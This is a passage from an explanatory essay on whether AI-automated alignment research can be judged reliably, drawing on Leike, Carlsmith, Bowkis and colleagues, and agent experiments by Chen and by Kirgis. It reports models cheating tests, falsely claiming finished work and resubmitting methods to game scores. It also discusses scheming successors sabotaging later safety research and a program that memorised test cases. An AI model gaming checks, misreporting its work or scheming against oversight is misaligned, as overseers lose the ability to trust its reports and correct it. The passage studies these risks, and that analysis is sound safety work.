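Long programmes also depend on choosing the right problem. Chen and colleagues argue that better checking of results doesn't solve the separate problem of deciding what deserves to be checked. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they did not measure how well their models choose problems, since they gave the models the problems. They still put their results into a forecasting model of AI progress, which moved its median date for superhuman AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that models are improving as fast at real frontier research as on eight small problems with quick, reliable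 scores.

The small model's results outside NLP come closest here to testing whether forecasting skill carries over. Its training helped in other fields, but much less than in NLP, even though the questions had the same form and the answers came from similar rankings. Predicting the outcome of a twenty-year programme is a much bigger change from the training task than switching fields.

Researchers could test this more directly by asking the same forecasters about experiments that take a day, a month, a year and five years. They could start with old projects and a model trained only on papers from before those projects began. But few long projects have clear outcomes, and it is hard to keep later knowledge out of the training data. If accuracy fell steadily as the experiments got longer, a funder would have some basis for deciding how much to trust a twenty-year forecast.

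## Alignment research done by AI systems: who can judge it

Some AI developers want AI systems to do the alignment research on their own more capable successors. Human researchers are few and slow compared with AI systems, so they may not finish the research before somebody builds those successors. Nobody can safely check its final result, whereas anyone can grade a forecast about a benchmark once the experiment is over.

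Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, explained OpenAI's plan for the alignment problem. People would only have to build an AI system that could make more progress on the problem than they can, and then check its work, rather than solve the whole problem themselves.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes how such a plan might proceed. Developers start with an AI agent that they have good reason to think is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Many copies of the agent then work with human researchers to make its successor safe. Together they produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the successor, which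 helps assess the system after it. People hand over more of the research each time.

The target is a successor that behaves well once it has real power. The canister funder cannot test its alloy because the test would take ten thousand years. A developer could test the successor tomorrow by giving it real power, but if the developer had wrongly judged it safe, the test itself could cause a catastrophe. Researchers therefore rely on proxy measures, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models.

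A wrong assessment can also damage later ones, because an approved scheming system could sabotage the research on every system after it. If each generation's assessment has an independent 3 percent chance of approving a scheming successor, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations is 26 percent.

### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

Leike expects the plan to work because he thinks evaluating research is easier than producing it. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and people can compare phones they couldn't build. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes at least a few months of full-time work, while its reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept 77 percent of them.

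That figure is less impressive than it looks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the NeurIPS experiments as evidence that reviewing is unreliable, because a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Both figures are consistent with each committee accepting about 23 percent of papers. Two committees that each accepted 23 percent at random would agree on 65 percent of papers, mostly by rejecting the same ones.

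Leike himself points out exceptions. People who buy food supplements cannot tell what is in them without laboratory equipment. Finding a deliberately hidden flaw in a program may be harder than writing the program again. He also leaves open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, for example when code is too risky to run before it is reviewed.

A good reply to the claim that alignment research is too hard to judge is that people would then be in trouble even without AI researchers, because a person who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked.

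In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why judging AI work could still be harder than judging human work. People usually know something about how a colleague produced a result. A manager's review may catch accidental bugs but miss ones an employee hid on purpose. The review is still useful if the manager has good reason to think the employee is honest. Reviewers often lack such a reason to trust an AI system, so they have to rely more on the work itself.

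### What experiments and proofs can settle

Carlsmith ranks research by how well people can check it. The easiest kind to check aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. The next easiest is what he calls normal science, in which researchers check ideas with experiments or formal proofs. The hardest is conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, as they do in philosophy.

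The ranking depends on how people can check an idea, not on how deep it is. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but others could test its predictions, so it does not count as conceptual research in this sense. Carlsmith does count the work on logical uncertainty that Open Philanthropy's reviewers struggled with.

He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to judge the conceptual part. But he accepts that a safety case for an AI system is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

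Experimental work also depends on conceptual judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret the model's behaviour and how to present the results. If the tested model makes a false statement, somebody has to decide whether it was lying or simply wrong. If that decision is mistaken, an honesty score can rise for years without making anyone safer, just as doctors could measure extra heartbeats accurately and still choose a harmful drug.

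*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* makes the best case for having such numbers anyway. Without an agreed measure, alignment researchers can't easily tell which projects are working and tend to defer to a few prominent people. The essay proposes planting a flaw in a model, such as a hidden goal, and measuring how often an AI auditor finds it with different tools. LIGO's team tested itself with fake signals for much the same reason. The essay also warns that researchers could end up with tools that work only on planted flaws.

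One commenter objected that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones. The author replied that solving a problem nobody else can is a good way to prove an insight is real. That answer is fair when such a problem exists, but for superhuman AI the most important problem is too dangerous to use as a test.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the research agents are not scheming. They are concerned with *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, but it is easy to supervise because people are good at it, even if they cannot say exactly how they do it.

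An agent trained on people's verdicts about such tasks learns to avoid the errors that people notice. Suppose its research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 20 percent of the subtle ones. They find 55 errors and miss 45. If training then cuts the obvious errors to 10 and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, reviewers find 19 and miss 41. The research has improved, but much less than the reviewers would think. Training can also add subtle errors, as it did for the models that learned to win approval from hurried evaluators.

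AI systems may make mistakes that people do not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model it is testing. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that no human can follow.

Current models make errors that look like success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. People caught these errors, but the argument is about errors they would not catch, so direct evidence for it is hard to get.

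Human researchers have their own blind spots, and whole fields have believed in things that do not exist, such as the ether. Later experiments usually correct such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on this, because the event that exposes an overconfident safety assessment might be the deployment of a dangerous system.

### How sound papers add up to a false assurance

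Even if every paper is sound, somebody has to combine their results. Suppose a developer initially thinks a successor is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Ten papers then all favour "safe", and each result is three times as likely if the successor is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the odds that the successor is safe rise to $3^{10}$, or 59,049, to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.002 percent.

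Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the papers share a false assumption, and that they would then favour "safe" whatever the truth. They might all rely on the same mistaken theory of why AI agents behave as they do. For simplicity, assume that a safe successor always produces favourable papers. An unsafe one produces ten of them with probability

$$0.2+0.8\times\left(\tfrac13\right)^{10}\approx0.20$$

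and so

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{ten favourable papers})\approx\frac{0.5\times0.20}{0.5\times0.20+0.5\times1}\approx0.17$$

| Favourable papers | Chance of "unsafe" if papers are independent | Chance of "unsafe" with a possible shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 4% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 17% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 17% |

If the ten papers might share an error, the first three provide almost all the reassurance, and another ninety would add almost nothing. A developer who treats the ten as independent underestimates the danger by a factor of about ten thousand.

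The result is worse if safe systems sometimes get unfavourable papers. Suppose that, when the assumption is true, each paper has a 0.75 probability of favouring "safe" if the successor is safe and 0.25 if it is unsafe. The ratio is still three to one, but a safe successor would get ten favourable papers out of ten only about 6 percent of the time. A perfect record therefore mainly suggests that the assumption is false, and it lowers the chance that the successor is unsafe only from 50 to 45 percent.

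Testing the assumption would help much more than writing another paper that relies on it. In the simpler example, cutting the chance that the assumption is false from 20 to 2 percent would cut the chance of an unsafe successor from 17 to 2 percent. But researchers can only test an assumption they have noticed. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written papers to share more hidden assumptions than human-written ones, because the agents writing them have the same training and often the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour).

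### Automated researchers with a score to improve

AI agents have already done some alignment research, mostly on problems that a computer can score. One is *weak-to-strong training*, in which a strong model learns from the imperfect answers of a weaker one. It is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers measure success with the performance gap recovered:

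$$\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score after training on correct answers}-\text{weak teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60, the student 75, and a strong model trained on correct answers 80, the student has recovered 75 percent of the gap between the teacher and the strong model. Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment in which several AI agents worked in parallel to improve this kind of training. The agents did better than a limited human comparison, and a program could score them because the researchers had the correct answers. People who supervise a superhuman system on questions they cannot answer will be unable to calculate the gap.

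In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents at Anthropic the broader task of correcting ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattering users by agreeing with them. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose ways to train the fault out of a small model and share their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

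The ground truth was a set of benchmark scores. Agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve any of them. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden from the agents and also used Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated multi-turn situations. The top method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing did better in almost all the audits and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

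This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests. The safeguards mattered, because agents that worked on only one benchmark found methods that did not generalise. Two extra runs showed how far the measures can still diverge. When Chen and colleagues made agents propose more novel methods, scores on the main benchmarks stayed the same or improved. In the audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery.

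Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably contributed too.

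The agents' ideas were very similar. For flattery, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and for power seeking, 95 percent used the same general type of training. A large number of AI-written papers may therefore contain only a few independent ideas. The similarity does not prove that AI systems think more alike than people do, because the agents had read the same survey of the literature.

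Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the study's reported results came from this cheating. But the same model ran the agents and confirmed the cases, so it could have missed tricks for the same reasons the agents did.

A smaller experiment came closer to the plan for successors. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that version's Petri score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. That is impressive for about 60 hours of work, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on the same audit used to measure the final result.

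### Open questions and rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research with no score to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles what a model was trained on. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate computing time for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

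The reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that none could work.

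The agents also received criticism from AI reviewers, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. It listed many of the problems that the human experts later considered most serious, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They had time left, and each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

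Expert opinion served as the ground truth, and the experts knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, and some had co-written the study. This could have made them harsher, though it is unlikely to explain such low scores. Two papers is also a very small sample. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

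The studies suggest that agents can do research when somebody supplies a score, but not when they have to decide what would count as an answer. The studies' very different standards may explain part of this pattern, because beating an untrained model on a benchmark is much easier than meeting the standard of a top conference.

An encouraging score can mislead even in a field with good tests, such as chip design. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), written by one professor and seven students, describes eight trials in which agents tried to improve chip-design software. In one, the agents found the best possible solution to a simplified model of a circuit, but the resulting physical design could be worse. In another, they improved parts of a program that decides where components go, but the complete program missed its target of a 5 percent improvement.

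A third program passed hundreds of checks without containing the general method it was supposed to use. It recognised each test circuit and returned a good solution from storage. Zhu and colleagues discovered this by giving it circuits that were not stored. In all three trials, they could find the problem by running the real software on a real task, but alignment researchers cannot safely do the same with a superhuman successor.

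### Breaking the question up

If a judgement is too hard for people, they can try splitting it into easier ones. AI assistants can help, and people can check the assistants on simpler tasks. Carlsmith doubts that this works for every subject. For example, a large team of untrained online workers probably could not evaluate new string theory, however small each worker's task was. But he points out that at first developers only need to judge research at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier than judging superhuman work.

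Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with splitting a question into smaller ones. First, some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much can be learned about the successor from an experiment on a deliberately flawed model. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Second, the answers have to be combined. In the ten-paper example, reviewers could judge every paper correctly and still get the total badly wrong.

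*Debate* is another way to find the part that needs checking. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, who may then need to check only the step on which they disagree. Debate suits a chain of deductions, because one false step breaks the chain. A safety assessment is more like a body of evidence in which no single item is decisive, and the main error may be in how the items are related.

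An honest debater may also be unable to expose a false claim. If its opponent claims that a huge number is prime, it may have to find a divisor to refute the claim, which can be extremely hard. Leike replies that people should reject any claim that comes without evidence they can check. The rule is safe, but people who follow it would also reject some correct research. If the successor's safety depended on that research, the developer would have to delay deployment or risk ignoring the rule.

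### Trusting skills to carry over

Developers can also train agents on research tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Carlsmith suggests testing this in stages. If a model trained on easy physics problems also does well on harder ones, that is some reason to trust it on problems too hard for people to check.

The last stage is still speculative. Bowkis and colleagues imagine training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, so that it can later design a test that reveals whether a model is honest. But the agent would learn what the existing tests measure, including their mistakes. Leike, who is optimistic about automated research, says that relying mainly on training to transfer in this way means "flying blind", because nobody would know if it had stopped working.

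The evidence so far is not very encouraging. Models trained to predict results in language research lost most of their advantage over a general model when tested in other fields. The agents in the study of open questions were excellent engineers but lacked good judgement about when they had answered the question.

### Fixing the plan beforehand

A reviewer who sees only a finished study may not know what is missing. If the researchers planned 24 runs and reported only the 20 that worked, the report can still look consistent. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose recording an approved plan that an agent cannot change, then comparing it with what the agent did. The plan can allow changes if it states in advance which ones are acceptable.

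Eighteen AI judges reviewed eight pairs of study reports, each with one sound version and one containing a fault, without seeing the approved plans. The judges flagged 104 of the 144 faulty cases. In the other 40, they declined to decide or failed to answer, but they never called a faulty study clean. Between 16 and 18 judges caught each fault that left a visible contradiction, such as unequal computing budgets. But only 2 noticed that a study was missing an explanation of how its data was divided, and only 1 noticed a missing results file.

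A simple program with access to the plans caught all eight faults. Waks and Glocker had written all the cases themselves and given the program the right rule for each fault, so this result does not show that the program was a better judge. It illustrates why a reviewer needs the plan to notice certain omissions.

Chen and colleagues used a similar safeguard. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and could not edit the paper afterwards. This prevents an agent from inventing a new aim to fit its results, as people often do. But a study can follow its plan exactly and still measure the wrong thing, such as extra heartbeats instead of deaths.

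### Research whose answer somebody already has

Overseers can test their methods of judging on finished research. They choose a question that has already been answered, make sure neither the judge nor the AI system has seen the answer, and check whether the judge reaches it. Carlsmith suggests asking physicists who do not know string theory to reproduce recent string theory results with help from an AI system that has not seen those results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest hiding errors in a collection of papers and counting how many a second team finds.

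The study of open questions was close to this, but it tested the researcher instead of the judge. The human reviewers already had their own answers to the questions. The AI reviewers did not, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything. A proper test of judges needs to include good research as well as bad.

Such a test would measure how strongly a reviewer's approval indicates that a report is sound. Suppose reviewers approve 90 percent of sound reports and 60 percent of reports with a serious hidden error. A sound report is then only 1.5 times as likely to be approved as a flawed one, and approval would raise an overseer's probability that a report is sound from 0.50 to 0.60. If AI assistance cut approval of the flawed reports to 10 percent, a sound report would be 9 times as likely to be approved, and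 approval would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.90. The overseer could also measure how often a second reviewer misses the same error as the first, and use that when combining their verdicts.

These tests take little effort relative to the harm a mistaken deployment could do, and researchers could start with the models they have. But most finished questions are ones that people managed to settle, so they are probably easier to judge than the questions a superhuman successor will raise. Tests that use hidden errors have a similar limit, because somebody has to think of each error to plant it. The essay on auditing suggests using faults that developers discovered only after releasing a model, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Nobody planted that fault, so an auditor that found it without already knowing about it would provide better evidence,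 but only about the kinds of fault that people eventually notice.
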